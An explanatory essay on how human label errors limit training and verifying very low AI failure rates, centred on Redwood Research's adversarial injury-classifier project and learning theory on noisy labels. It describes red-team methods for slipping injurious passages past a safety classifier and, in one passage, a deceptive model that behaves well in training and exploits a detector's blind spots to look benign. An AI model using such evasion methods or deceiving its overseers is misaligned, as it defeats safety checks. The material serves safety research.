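# Label error rates as a limit on how reliable a model can be made and shown to be

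## What does the argument claim, and where does it arise?

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments. Human judges read a sample of a model's outputs and label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model towards the kind of output they accepted. Judges make mistakes, so any label may be wrong. For most purposes these mistakes do little harm. For example, a writing assistant will still improve if its judges mislabel one draft in a hundred.

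The argument arises for outputs that a model must never produce. Suppose a developer wants such failures to make up fewer than one in a million of a model's outputs, but the judges who label outputs are wrong on one hard case in a hundred. Hard cases are outputs on which people err or disagree far more often than on typical ones. The judges' error rate is then ten thousand times the target failure rate. The argument is that training on such labels cannot push the failure rate below the judges' error rate, and testing with them cannot confirm that any other method has done so. The two rates have different denominators, since the target covers all outputs and the label error rate covers only hard cases. They can still be compared because the failures that remain after a good deal of training tend to be hard cases.

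Even a failure rate of one in a million means about a thousand failures in a billion outputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) imagine a developer who can pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the model produces hundreds of millions in use. If the model failed once in a million outputs, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of finding even one failure among 30,000 examined outputs, but the model would produce around 300 failures over 300 million.

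Researchers in this area tend to state the target in words rather than as a number. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event that people will not accept even once. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Ziegler worked, wanted a text generator that "(as far as we could tell) never" described a new injury, according to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The qualifier matters because people would not notice a failure they could not recognise. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan asked how low the risk should go, and Ziegler answered that it "certainly has to be very, very low" but gave no figure. The figure of one in a million is therefore an illustration.

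Researchers also differ on which outputs must never occur. Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe. The argument does not depend on where the line is drawn. A failure is an output of the kind that must never occur, whether or not any judge recognises it. The failure rate is the share of a model's outputs that are failures, on a stated distribution of inputs.

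### Adversarial training and its judge

Ordinary training does little to remove a model's rare failures because it seldom includes the inputs that cause them. In adversarial training, someone searches for inputs on which the model fails, a judge labels the results, and the developer retrains the model on them. The search then starts again.

Christiano described this loop in 2016 as a game between an agent, the model in training, and an adversary that plays the part of the world. They take turns, producing a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An oracle then judges whether the transcript is catastrophic. If it is, the transcript enters the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count of clean games resets to zero. If it is not, the adversary gets −1 and the count rises by one. After N clean games in a row, where N is set in advance,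 the agent moves on to a real episode, in which nobody has time to consult the oracle. An idealised version replaces the adversary with a search over every possible environment. Christiano notes that this version provably converges for a competent agent, but the search takes exponential time.

Everything in the loop depends on the oracle's verdict, and a wrong verdict does more damage than the loss of one training example. When the oracle labels a real catastrophe harmless, the agent learns nothing from it. The adversary receives −1 for having found it and so learns to look elsewhere, and the game counts towards the N clean ones that end the search. If the oracle instead labels harmless transcripts catastrophic at random, one time in a hundred, even a flawless agent will get through 1,000 consecutive games without a false alarm only about once in 23,000 attempts, so in practice the search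 never ends.

Ziegler and colleagues built a loop of this kind around a small task, using injury as a stand-in for catastrophe. Given three sentences of a story, a system had to add one more without introducing a new injury to any character. The team filtered the candidate sentences with a classifier, a model that scores how likely a passage is to contain an injury. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe, human labellers judged the passages, and the team trained a new classifier on the enlarged dataset.

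Redwood needed human labellers because no program could reliably tell whether a sentence introduces an injury. Much of the earlier work on language models had avoided this problem, either by choosing tasks whose answers could be checked automatically or by changing the text so slightly that the right answer presumably stayed the same. Redwood chose a task that required human judgement. Ziegler told Filan that realistic oversight would be fuzzy and involve people, and that researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult a person.

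The team tried to automate the adversary. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing passages on which the two gave very different answers. Often the passage was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it. A disagreement between two classifiers shows that at least one of them is wrong, but someone still has to determine which.

### Christiano's division of the problem

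Ziegler and colleagues cite Christiano's *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) as one of their sources for adversarial training. The framework that let them set aside the judge's accuracy comes from another of his essays, *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). It splits alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, into roughly two parts, "low stakes and handling catastrophes".

A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The main difficulty in such situations is giving the model a good training signal. The model will still make some bad decisions, but retraining corrects them before they add up. In Christiano's formal version, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned model, should stay within a constant multiple of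 ρk√T, where ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make and k is the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from what it did. The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. Where a single decision can do irreversible damage, ρ is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful. The other half of the problem is therefore to avoid rare catastrophic errors even when the training signal is good.

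The division is still in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that training by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, might be enough in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are acceptable.

Ziegler and colleagues worked on catastrophic failures and assumed that, during training, there is "an oversight process that can safely detect catastrophes in arbitrary new examples". They allowed that this process may be too expensive to run on every output once the model is in use. The argument from label error is that human labellers don't meet this assumption. They detect most failures in most examples, which is far short of the accuracy needed for a failure rate of one in a million.

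The assumption is reasonable as a way to isolate one research problem, and Christiano noted its limits from the start. In 2016 he warned that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, and he wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that together were more competent than the system being trained. In 2021 he expected that finding a good objective would resemble finding a good specification for adversarial training, so he did not regard the two halves as fully separate. The argument from label error assumes much less than his warning does, because it requires only that the people labeling are sometimes tired or puzzled, not that the system is powerful or deceptive.

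Low-stakes training is vulnerable to systematic label errors. Christiano's argument for the bound starts from a perfect objective and allows training to use estimates of it, provided they are unbiased. Labels can meet that condition if their errors cancel out on average, but not if they are always wrong in the same direction, however long training continues. The resulting loss may be tolerable where the stakes are low.

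### Ways for a label to be wrong

The label error rate is the share of labels that are wrong on a stated set of cases, and it combines errors with quite different consequences. Redwood's story task provides examples. Its labellers had to follow the most natural reading of the text and count illness and death as injuries.

A miss is a failure that the judge labels acceptable. For example, in one passage written to fool the classifier, a narrator insists that he is fine, and his companion tells him to look at his hand, then adds in exasperation, "It's your only one!" A labeller who takes this for a joke and labels it acceptable has missed that the narrator lost a hand. A false alarm is an acceptable output that the judge labels a failure, as when a labeller skims a sentence about a man slicing bread and marks it as an injury.

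Either kind can be random or systematic. A second, independent judgment of the same case would probably correct a random error, for example when a labeller reads about a plain stabbing and presses the wrong key. A systematic error is one that most judges would make on that case. In another of the passages, a character jumps to her death and sees her mother in the afterlife. In the next sentence her father is there too, smiling at her, so he must also have died. If most readers overlook this, a second reader will mislabel the sentence just as the first did.

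Error also differs from disagreement. The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which two labellers give different labels, and it is popular because it can be computed without knowing the right answers. If both labellers pass the sentence about the father, the case adds two wrong labels to the data but no disagreement. If one passes it and the other flags it, exactly one of them is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues found a disagreement rate of about 10 per cent on passages written to defeat their classifiers, so at least about 5 per cent of the individual labels were wrong. The disagreement rate sets no upper limit on the error rate, because it leaves out cases that both labellers got wrong.

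### The training claim and the verification claim

People often state the argument as one thought, that a model cannot be better than its judges. It is two claims with different premises.

The training claim is that a model fitted to wrong labels inherits their errors. It rests on the assumptions that the labels are the model's only source of information about which outputs are failures, and that training rewards the model for matching every label, including the wrong ones. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would accept whatever the judges accept, and would let failures through on hard cases as often as the judges miss them. Both assumptions can be challenged. A language model has already learned something about what injures people from the text it was trained on before it saw any labels, and a model that cannot memorise each label separately may average out the random errors.

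The verification claim is that a measurement cannot detect a rate smaller than its own error. It assumes that the developer estimates the failure rate by counting the outputs that judges label as failures, and has nothing more accurate with which to correct the count. If a million outputs include one failure, and judges wrongly flag one in a hundred of the good outputs, they will flag about ten thousand. The count would look the same if the model had failed five times or not at all. Judges can also miss failures, which lowers the count. If they never recognize some type of failure, the count for that type will be zero however often it occurs.

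Measuring reliability differently does not by itself remove the difficulty. Ziegler and colleagues accept that very low failure rates are hard to measure, and propose measuring instead the failure rate on examples that adversaries wrote to cause failures, and the effort it takes to find a new one. These measures help when failures are rare, but they still count only the failures that a judge confirms. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal workings, since even billions of sampled outputs might contain none. Its method would estimate how often a "catastrophe detector" flags the model's actions, so the detector's errors would carry over into the estimate.

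In its appendix, the Center examines what this means for a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training in order to do harm later. If the detector has a low but real chance of catching each kind of catastrophic action, the estimate will be poor but can still separate a deceptive model from a benign one. If the detector has no chance of catching some actions, and the model can identify them, the deceptive model can look benign. False alarms also make the comparison unreliable if they are more common than the deceptive model's slips. The Center still thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating such small probabilities than at specifying what counts as a catastrophe, and has given the detector lower priority.

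Either claim can be false while the other is true. Suppose the judges' errors are all random, and a model trained on many thousands of their labels becomes more reliable than any of them. If the developer tests it with the same judges, most of the apparent failures will still be the judges' mistakes. Or suppose the developer has a test set whose answers are known for certain, because its writers planted every injury themselves and checked that nothing else in the text could count as one. The developer can then measure the failure rate well, and may find that the model misses every kind of injury that its training labels consistently missed.

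## How accurate were the human judges in a real attempt at very low failure rates?

Redwood Research's injury filter allows a comparison between how often the finished system failed and how often the people who judged it disagreed. Paul Christiano proposed the project, and work began in August 2021. That September, Redwood announced that it aimed to build a system that never continued a story by injuring someone. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the announcement, was unsure how literally to take "never". He thought the practical goal might be "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". A system that is safe 99.9 per cent of the time has three nines. Ziegler and colleagues published the results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2022.

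### The filter and the attacks on it

In Redwood's story task, a language model called the generator proposed each new sentence, and a smaller model, the classifier, checked it. The generator had 2.7 billion parameters, and Redwood had trained it further on fan fiction. The classifier had 304 million parameters. If its score for a sentence exceeded a strict cut-off, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, giving up after 100 tries. Without the filter, about 2.4 per cent of the generator's sentences introduced an injury.

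Because injuries are rare in fiction, the team used rules of thumb to find scenes likely to contain them. For example, a sentence with the word "sliced", a weapon and no food usually described a wound. Labellers judged 166,210 training passages from this first round of collection and called about 10 per cent of them injurious. (A passage here is an opening together with the sentence that follows it.)

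The early classifiers made obvious mistakes. One accepted a passage in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the next sentence is "It had the effect that you'd expect." Redwood attacked its own classifier in three ways to find more mistakes like this.

Contractors first wrote passages from scratch. A web page showed them the classifier's score, and they could submit a passage if it scored below 5 per cent and they believed it contained an injury. They contributed 1,492 training examples. Labellers then judged only 46 per cent of these submissions injurious. The writers had a reason to stretch the definition, since an ambiguous injury is easier to get past a classifier, and "Unsure" labels may account for some of the gap between writers and labellers. The gap is still large for two groups who were supposed to be applying the same rule.

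The team next used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to paraphrase the contractors' passages. They kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted, usually five to ten for each original. GPT-3 could easily drop the injury while rewording a passage, in which case the classifier was right to accept the paraphrase, so the team needed people to check whether the injury remained. Labellers called 21 per cent of the 12,514 training paraphrases injurious.

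In the last attack, contractors started from a passage that already contained an injury and used software to disguise it. The software highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most listed first. This produced 4,904 training examples, and labellers called 62 per cent of them injurious.

Ziegler and colleagues reproduce one of these editing sessions. At the start, the narrator expects to search "over a hundred bodies in that building alone", and the classifier scores the passage at 67 per cent. After 23 minutes of edits, the score is down to 0.2 per cent and the narrator is tearing around "like a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that maze alone". The edits got the passage past the classifier, but they also produced a sentence that a human judge would struggle to interpret.

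### How Redwood collected the labels

More than 100 people labelled passages, but 25 of them supplied over 95 per cent of the labels. Redwood checked that labellers understood the task by comparing their answers on ten passages with those of its staff. It also audited a sample of their later work. Labellers did not know where a passage came from, so they had no warning that someone might have written it to deceive the classifier.

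Labellers judged 89 per cent of the training passages only once, and a mistake on one of these went into the training data unless an audit caught it. When a passage had conflicting labels, the team used a staff member's label if there was one, and otherwise the most common label. In a tie, it used the more cautious label. Shlegeris mentioned in 2021 that the team had run experiments on how accurate labellers needed to be for their data to improve the model, but Redwood Research did not give the results in the announcement.

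The team labelled the test data more carefully, with two people judging every passage and a more trusted judge settling any disagreement. The ordinary test set had 100,033 passages, for which the team sampled openings from its stories without looking for violence. Ziegler told Filan that labelling so many passages twice was expensive, which is partly why the team tested four classifiers on one set instead of collecting a new set for each. In May 2022 Redwood Research put the cost of labelling 30,000 examples at about $10,000. At that price per label, labelling every passage in the ordinary test set twice would have cost about $67,000.

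### How often two labellers disagreed

The two labellers disagreed about 391 passages in the ordinary test set, or 0.391 per cent. They disagreed about 351 of the adversarial test passages, which Ziegler and colleagues report as 10.2 per cent.

The second percentage does not fit the rest of the paper. If 351 passages are 10.2 per cent of the total, there were about 3,440 adversarial test passages. The paper lists only 1,584, all tool-assisted rewrites, and 351 is 22.2 per cent of 1,584. Adding the 1,513 rewrites that the team held back for validation gives 3,097, which does not match either. The paper does not explain the difference, so the real rate could be about 10 per cent or more than 20 per cent.

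The average labeller's error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate, which gives the minimums in the last row of the table.

| | Ordinary test passages | Adversarial test passages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of passages | 100,033 | About 3,440 implied; 1,584 listed |
| Disagreements | 391 | 351 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.391% | 10.2% as reported; 22.2% of the listed passages |
| Minimum error rate of an average labeller | 0.2% | 5.1%, or 11.1% on the smaller total |

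The disagreement rate on ordinary passages is low largely because so few of them contain anything like an injury. In one, for example, a mother hands her son a watch. Leaving out the passages that both labellers called harmless gives a better idea of how hard the real decisions were. The final labels marked 2,447 ordinary passages as injurious, either because both labellers flagged them or because the labellers disagreed and the third judge decided there was an injury. Depending on how the third judge ruled on the 391 disagreements, at least one labeller flagged between 2,447 and 2,838 passages. The two labellers therefore disagreed on 14 to 16 per cent of the ordinary passages that at least one of them flagged.

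Some of these disagreements may be accidental. If labellers pressed the wrong key once in a thousand passages, that alone would produce about 200 disagreements in a test set of this size. The 14 to 16 per cent therefore includes both careless mistakes on easy passages and real doubt about difficult ones, and the published totals do not separate them.

The adversarial passages were often difficult even for a careful reader. In one, John tells Sara that if he manages to wound a man, he will text her about the weather. The passage ends with a text from John predicting snow, and a labeller has to connect the two to realise that John has wounded someone. A misunderstanding with the labelling company also left labellers without an "Unsure" option on the test passages, so some of the disagreements may come from people who had to guess.

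How often judges disagree depends on the attack as well as on the judges. Ziegler and colleagues observed that contractors tended to write borderline passages, especially against the classifiers with more adversarial training. The task encouraged this, because contractors had to make the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. Once a classifier reliably catches stabbings, attackers are left with hints and implications, which people disagree about more often. In an adversarial training project, labels may therefore get less reliable as the model improves.

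### What the filter achieved

The team compared four classifiers. It trained the baseline without adversarial examples, then added one more kind of attack to the training data for each of the others. On the ordinary test set, it counted false negatives, which were passages that labellers had called injurious but the classifier accepted.

The system keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one, so an opening that usually leads to violence gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Dividing the false negatives by the number of accepted passages would therefore not give the failure rate of the whole system. To correct for this, the team generated 100 new sentences for an opening and measured the share, *p*, that the classifier accepted. They gave each accepted passage a weight of 1/*p*, so a passage whose opening had a 5 per cent acceptance rate counted 20 times. The estimated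 failure rate was the weighted share of accepted passages that labellers had called injurious.

| Classifier's training data | False negatives among 2,447 injurious passages | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) | Harmless passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 25.5% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 27.8% |
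| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 24.5% |

The filter reduced the share of outputs with injuries from 2.4 per cent to between 0.002 and 0.005 per cent. The baseline classifier did about as well as the others, so adversarial training brought no measurable gain on ordinary stories. The classifiers' false-negative counts differ by only one, and all four intervals include zero. Ziegler and colleagues think the intervals are probably too narrow. Their sample contained so few false negatives that it may have missed some that carry a large weight, and these would raise the estimate substantially.

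Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes to find an adversarial example against the baseline and 26 minutes against the final classifier. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, a factor of 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.5).

Label errors affect the measured doubling in time per attack much less than they affect the failure rate. Another contractor checked each attack to confirm that the passage was injurious. If one in ten confirmed attacks contained no injury, the true time per attack would be about 14.5 minutes against the baseline and 29 against the final classifier, which is still double. The comparison would change only if labellers made many more mistakes about attacks on one classifier than on the other. That is possible, since the attacks on the final classifier were more ambiguous, but extra false confirmations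 there would mean that the real improvement was larger than measured.

### Re-reading the remaining failures

The false negatives in the table come from only four passages, because several classifiers accepted the same ones. Ziegler and colleagues printed all four with their own view of whether each was really injurious.

- A speaker thinks about dying and says that she will not die forgotten. The new sentence continues, "Not like Alex." The researchers considered this clearly injurious, since it mentions a new character who died. The first three classifiers accepted it, and the final one did not.
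- A character advises someone to remember "your past life in this life". This probably means that a person died at some earlier time, which the researchers called technically injurious but far from a direct description of an injury. All four classifiers accepted it.
- After a fight that leaves one character with a cut on the arm, someone remarks that a person will have to stay for a couple of nights. The researchers thought this arguably meant that the injuries were worse than expected, but saw other plausible readings. Only the classifier with handwritten attacks in its training data accepted it.
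- Storm tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" when she last saw him. The researchers thought he had probably been hurt or ill, but he might have been drunk. Only the final classifier accepted it.

The final classifier's two failures were the passages about the past life and Logan's appearance, and neither was clear-cut. If only the clear case counted, the first three classifiers would have one false negative each and the final classifier would have none, so its estimated failure rate would fall from 2.2 per 100,000 to zero. Adversarial training would then appear to have helped, whereas the official count shows no change. A difference of one passage is weak evidence either way.

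This re-reading could lower the count but not raise it, because it covered only passages that labellers had already called injurious. If both labellers overlooked an injury and the classifier accepted it too, the passage stayed in the test set as a correct acceptance. The final classifier accepted roughly 74,000 passages, and two overlooked injuries among them would have doubled the number of false negatives.

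### Redwood's later account

Redwood Research announced the results in a May 2022 post and later added a note at the top saying that its tone was "overly positive" given how weak the results were. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood also expressed regret for having given a misleading impression. The team could still find failures by sampling at random. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

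After the paper came out, a member of the team used the rewriting tools to construct a much cruder failure in about 40 minutes. In it, a man is enjoying a garden with the woman he loves when his eyes explode "and he died instantly", though he gives some advice about patrol vehicles and night-time spying before he dies. The classifier gave this a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. A researcher took about an hour to find a very similar passage, included in the paper's appendix, in which the man's heart explodes.

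Any labeller would recognise this death as an injury, so the judges' error rate does not explain why the classifier accepted it. None of Redwood Research's explanations involves label error. One is that the contractors' attacks were too mild. They wrote mostly borderline passages, so the classifier never trained on anything as blatant as the exploding eyes. Another is that the team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the tools. Many contractors also found a simple trick and repeated it, and the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of their edits without getting better at recognising injuries.

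The classifiers were also small, and they did not learn their roughly 6,000 adversarial examples well. The classifier rated fewer than 1 per cent of held-back rewrites as more likely than not to be injurious, though labellers had called most such rewrites injurious. The filter still blocked many of them because its strict cut-off rejected anything rated as having even a slight chance of injury. Wrong labels on 5 or even 11 per cent of the rewrites could not have produced such a poor fit.

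The training claim concerns a model that has learned to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. The project offers limited evidence about that claim because Redwood's classifier was still far from reproducing the labels on its adversarial examples. A larger model, stronger attacks and more frequent retraining might have removed many of its failures before label errors became the main obstacle. Redwood Research did not conclude from the project that adversarial training fails, since the team's own choices could explain the results.

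The remaining failures only partly support the idea that a well-trained model fails mainly on hard cases. On ordinary passages, three of the four false negatives were open to dispute. Under deliberate attack, however, the classifier could still accept an explicit death if someone surrounded it with sufficiently strange text.

### Is an error rate of one in a hundred realistic?

Redwood's labellers had an average error rate of at least 5 per cent on adversarial passages, so one error in a hundred is too low an estimate for hard cases. On ordinary passages, their error rate may have been below 1 per cent. Disagreements between the two labellers establish a rate of only 0.2 per cent there. To reach 1 per cent, both would also have had to make the same mistake on about 800 passages, which is a third of the number of injuries in the entire test set. That is conceivable if labellers often overlooked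 implied injuries, but there is no sign of this in the published results.

The error rate relevant to a developer therefore depends on the kind of case. "A per cent or more" reasonably describes how often people misjudge passages written to be misleading, but it doesn't describe their error rate on typical outputs well, since most of those are plainly harmless.

These rates come from one project with one definition of injury. Redwood chose a simple task partly so that people without special training could recognise failures, and labellers might do worse at deciding whether a long computer program contained a hidden flaw. They might do better with a narrower kind of failure. Ziegler told Filan that the project's broad definition gave the classifier "very ambiguous, borderline examples", and the labellers had to judge the same ones. Some of their answers count as errors only because they had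 to choose yes or no for a sentence with two reasonable readings.

The labellers' minimum error rate on ordinary passages was 0.2 per cent, about 90 times the final system's estimated failure rate of 0.0022 per cent, even though the classifier had learned mostly from passages that one person had read once. Judged against the final labels, the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious passages, or 0.08 per cent. A single labeller may have missed as many as 8 per cent, depending on how the third judge settled the disagreements. The classifier missed fewer partly because it rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

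## Can a model end up more reliable than the labels it was trained on?

Redwood's classifier may have missed a smaller share of injuries than the individual labellers whose labels it was trained on. Whether a model can be more reliable than its labels depends on which cases are mislabelled, although the training claim holds that a model fitted to wrong labels inherits their errors. Learning theorists have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly for rules that sort cases into two classes. Here the classes are failures and acceptable outputs, and a model that produces only what its rule accepts will fail whenever the rule accepts a failure.

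### Random errors at a constant rate

The simplest assumption is that judges mislabel each case independently with the same probability, *e*. Angluin and Laird introduced this model of label noise in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). A rule's true error, *t*, is the share of cases it gets wrong, and its measured error is the share on which it disagrees with the label.

A rule disagrees with the label either because the rule is right and the label wrong, or because the rule is wrong and the label right. If both are wrong they agree, as there are only two possible answers. Adding up the disagreements gives:

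measured error = (1 − *t*) × *e* + *t* × (1 − *e*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *t*

As long as *e* is below one half, the measured error rises with the true error, so a learner that looks for the rule with the lowest measured error will find the correct rule if it has enough data and can represent that rule. If the judges are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a perfect rule has a measured error of exactly 1 per cent, and a rule that is wrong once in a million cases has a measured error of 1.000098 per cent. The difference favours the perfect rule, though a developer would struggle to detect it in a test. The training claim is therefore false for random errors at a constant rate.

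This works even if misses and false alarms are not equally common, as long as judges catch each failure and pass each acceptable output more than half the time. A rule that classifies an output correctly will then match its labels more often than a rule that gets it wrong.

Random errors do increase the amount of data a learner needs. If a wrong rule differs from the correct one on one case in a million, only labels on those cases can separate the two. When every label is right, a single such case eliminates the wrong rule, and a learner needs about 4.6 million randomly sampled cases to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing one. When a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the learner has to see more right labels than wrong ones on those cases. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a majority is wrong, shows that multiplying the number of cases by 1/(1 − 2√(*e*(1 − *e*))) is enough.

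| Label error rate | Multiplier | Cases that suffice to eliminate the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4.6 million |
| 1% | 1.25 | 5.7 million |
| 10% | 2.5 | 11.5 million |
| 40% | 49 | 228 million |

A learner that must rule out more rival hypotheses needs more cases, but label errors multiply that number by the same factor however many hypotheses there are. The factor grows without limit as the error rate approaches one half. At one half, each label is a coin flip, and the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* observes that no amount of computing time makes learning possible.

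At a label error rate of 1 per cent, training needs many labels mainly because informative cases, those on which the model's rule and the correct rule differ, are rare. Redwood's first round of training data contained about 166,000 passages, far short of the 4.6 million randomly chosen passages needed even with perfect labels. Adversarial training reduces the number needed by searching for informative cases. If every labelled case were informative, a few labels would be enough. However, judges make more errors on such cases, so the error rate can no longer be assumed constant.

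### Errors that are more common on some cases

In a more realistic model, called Massart noise, each case has its own label error rate. These rates are unknown, except that none exceeds some maximum, η, which is below one half.

In principle, the correct rule still fits the labels best, provided each case is mislabelled less than half the time. If judges mislabel a case 30 per cent of the time, the correct answer differs from the label 30 per cent of the time and the wrong answer differs 70 per cent of the time, so a rule that gets the case wrong has a higher measured error. The number of examples a learner needs is also manageable, but checking every possible rule against the data would take far too long.

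Most of the theoretical results on this question concern halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features of a case and compare the total with a threshold. Until 2019 nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could learn a halfspace with an error of even 49 per cent from labels with 1 per cent Massart noise. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave an algorithm whose measured error comes as close to η as the user likes. Its error against the correct rule is guaranteed to be at most about 2η. When η is 1 per cent, that bound is about 2 per cent, or 20,000 times a target of one in a million. More data does not improve the guarantee.

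When errors have a constant rate, a learner can allow for their average effect on every label and fit the whole dataset at once, normally by minimising a convex function. This is a smooth substitute for the error count that a computer can minimise reliably. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that under Massart noise no such function, applied to the whole dataset, guarantees a result even slightly better than guessing. Their algorithm still minimises one, but uses the resulting rule only on cases far from its threshold, where they could show that the error is low. It then starts again on the remaining cases. Roughly speaking, the error stops falling near η because, where the rule disagrees with 1 per cent of the labels, nothing in the labels distinguishes mistakes by the rule from a correct rule and judges who err at the maximum rate.

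Later work suggests that no efficient algorithm can do much better. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) showed this for algorithms that use only averages over the data. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) extended the result to all efficient algorithms in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, assuming that a problem called Learning with Errors is hard. The problem is to tell whether a set of equations was built from a secret solution, with small errors added, or is random. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this, but one that learned halfspaces too well under Massart noise could be used to do it.

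The hardness result holds even if almost every label is correct, because the learner is limited by the highest error rate on any case, which may be far above the average. This is a problem for a developer whose judges are nearly perfect on typical outputs but wrong one time in a hundred on a few hard ones. The difficulty disappears only if label errors are so rare that a training set large enough to learn from would probably contain none, because the learner can then accept any halfspace that agrees with all the labels.

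It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The proof relies on specially constructed sets of cases, and efficient algorithms can get close to the best possible error if the cases follow a simple pattern. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes several that work when the cases are spread evenly over a sphere. Neural networks face the same problem on the constructed cases, because the proof covers learners that may output any rule a computer can evaluate efficiently. But nobody has shown that stories or computer programs resemble those cases, and a language model has already learned a great deal from text before it sees the labels. The theorems therefore do not establish a limit for language models, but they do show that enough data does not guarantee success when the error rate varies.

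### Errors that most judges share

When most judges get a case wrong, however, the wrong answer fits the data better than the correct one, and a larger dataset only makes the model more confident in it. For example, if 60 per cent of judges miss a particular failure, the wrong answer matches 60 per cent of the labels and the correct answer only 40 per cent. Redwood's passage about the father in the afterlife could be such a case.

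A model that imitates its judges perfectly will miss any failure that most of them miss. Systematic label errors therefore limit how reliable a model can be made, as long as the labels are its only guide. Collecting more votes from similar judges will not help, since the majority is wrong. A test set labelled by the same judges may also hide the problem. *Working with Label Errors in NLP* warns that when training and test labels contain the same systematic errors, a model can perform better on the test than it would in the real world.

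A reader commenting on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about AI risk, compares the two types of error to different ways of mixing a pack of cards. Every card in the pack should show a 0, but someone has swapped in some 1s. If the 1s are a minority and fall at random, the best strategy is to predict 0 every time, which is right for every card in a clean pack. If the 1s always come at the same positions, a good learner will predict 1 at those positions and be wrong there in a clean pack.

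Developers can catch some of these cases with a strict cut-off. Suppose a model learns to predict what share of judges would flag an output, and the developer rejects anything above 5 per cent. This rejects the failure that 60 per cent of judges miss, because the other 40 per cent would flag it. Only failures that 5 per cent of judges or fewer would notice get through. But the system also discards many acceptable outputs that a few judges would flag by mistake. Redwood's filter, which had a strict cut-off, discarded about a quarter of the harmless passages.

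### Labels that someone has corrupted

Kearns and Li studied learning when an adversary supplies a share *b* of the training examples, choosing both the cases and their labels to do the most damage. They found that no learner can then guarantee an error below *b*/(1 − *b*). According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, this holds for any non-trivial class of rules and any number of examples.

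To see why, suppose two rules differ only on one kind of case, such as threats in a particular code, which makes up a share *p* of real cases. The adversary supplies a share *b* of the training data, all of it coded threats with the wrong label. Correctly labelled coded threats make up (1 − *b*) × *p* of the data. If these two shares are equal, coded threats carry each label equally often, and the data would look the same if the other rule were correct and the adversary had reversed its labels. The learner therefore can't tell which rule is correct, and if it chooses the wrong one, it will mislabel every coded threat. The two shares are equal when *p* is *b*/(1 − *b*).

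If *b* is 1 per cent, the limit is 1.01 per cent. To guarantee an error rate no higher than one in a million, a developer would have to keep the corrupted share below about one in a million. A single corrupted example would exceed that share in a dataset the size of Redwood's first round.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy despite random errors, but that when errors are adversarial, the share of corrupted data is essentially a lower limit on any algorithm's error. Tired labellers do not concentrate their mistakes on one kind of case to mislead a model, so this limit overstates the damage from ordinary human error. It is more relevant to a developer who cannot rule out a hostile labeller.

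### From hard cases to all outputs

People who make the argument from label error tend to compare an error rate on hard cases directly with a target for all outputs. To convert one into the other, call an input hard if the model's output for it is a hard case, and suppose that the model imitates its judges perfectly and makes no mistakes on other inputs. The lowest failure rate it can reach is then:

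limit = share of deployment inputs that are hard × share of those inputs with a systematic miss

If the labels systematically miss 1 per cent of hard inputs, a target of one failure in a million outputs allows at most one input in ten thousand to be hard. If one input in a hundred is hard, the lowest failure rate the model can reach is one in ten thousand outputs. A label error rate of 1 per cent on hard inputs means a systematic miss rate below 1 per cent, because the errors also include random ones and false alarms. If only a tenth of the errors were systematic misses, the same target would allow one input in a thousand to be hard.

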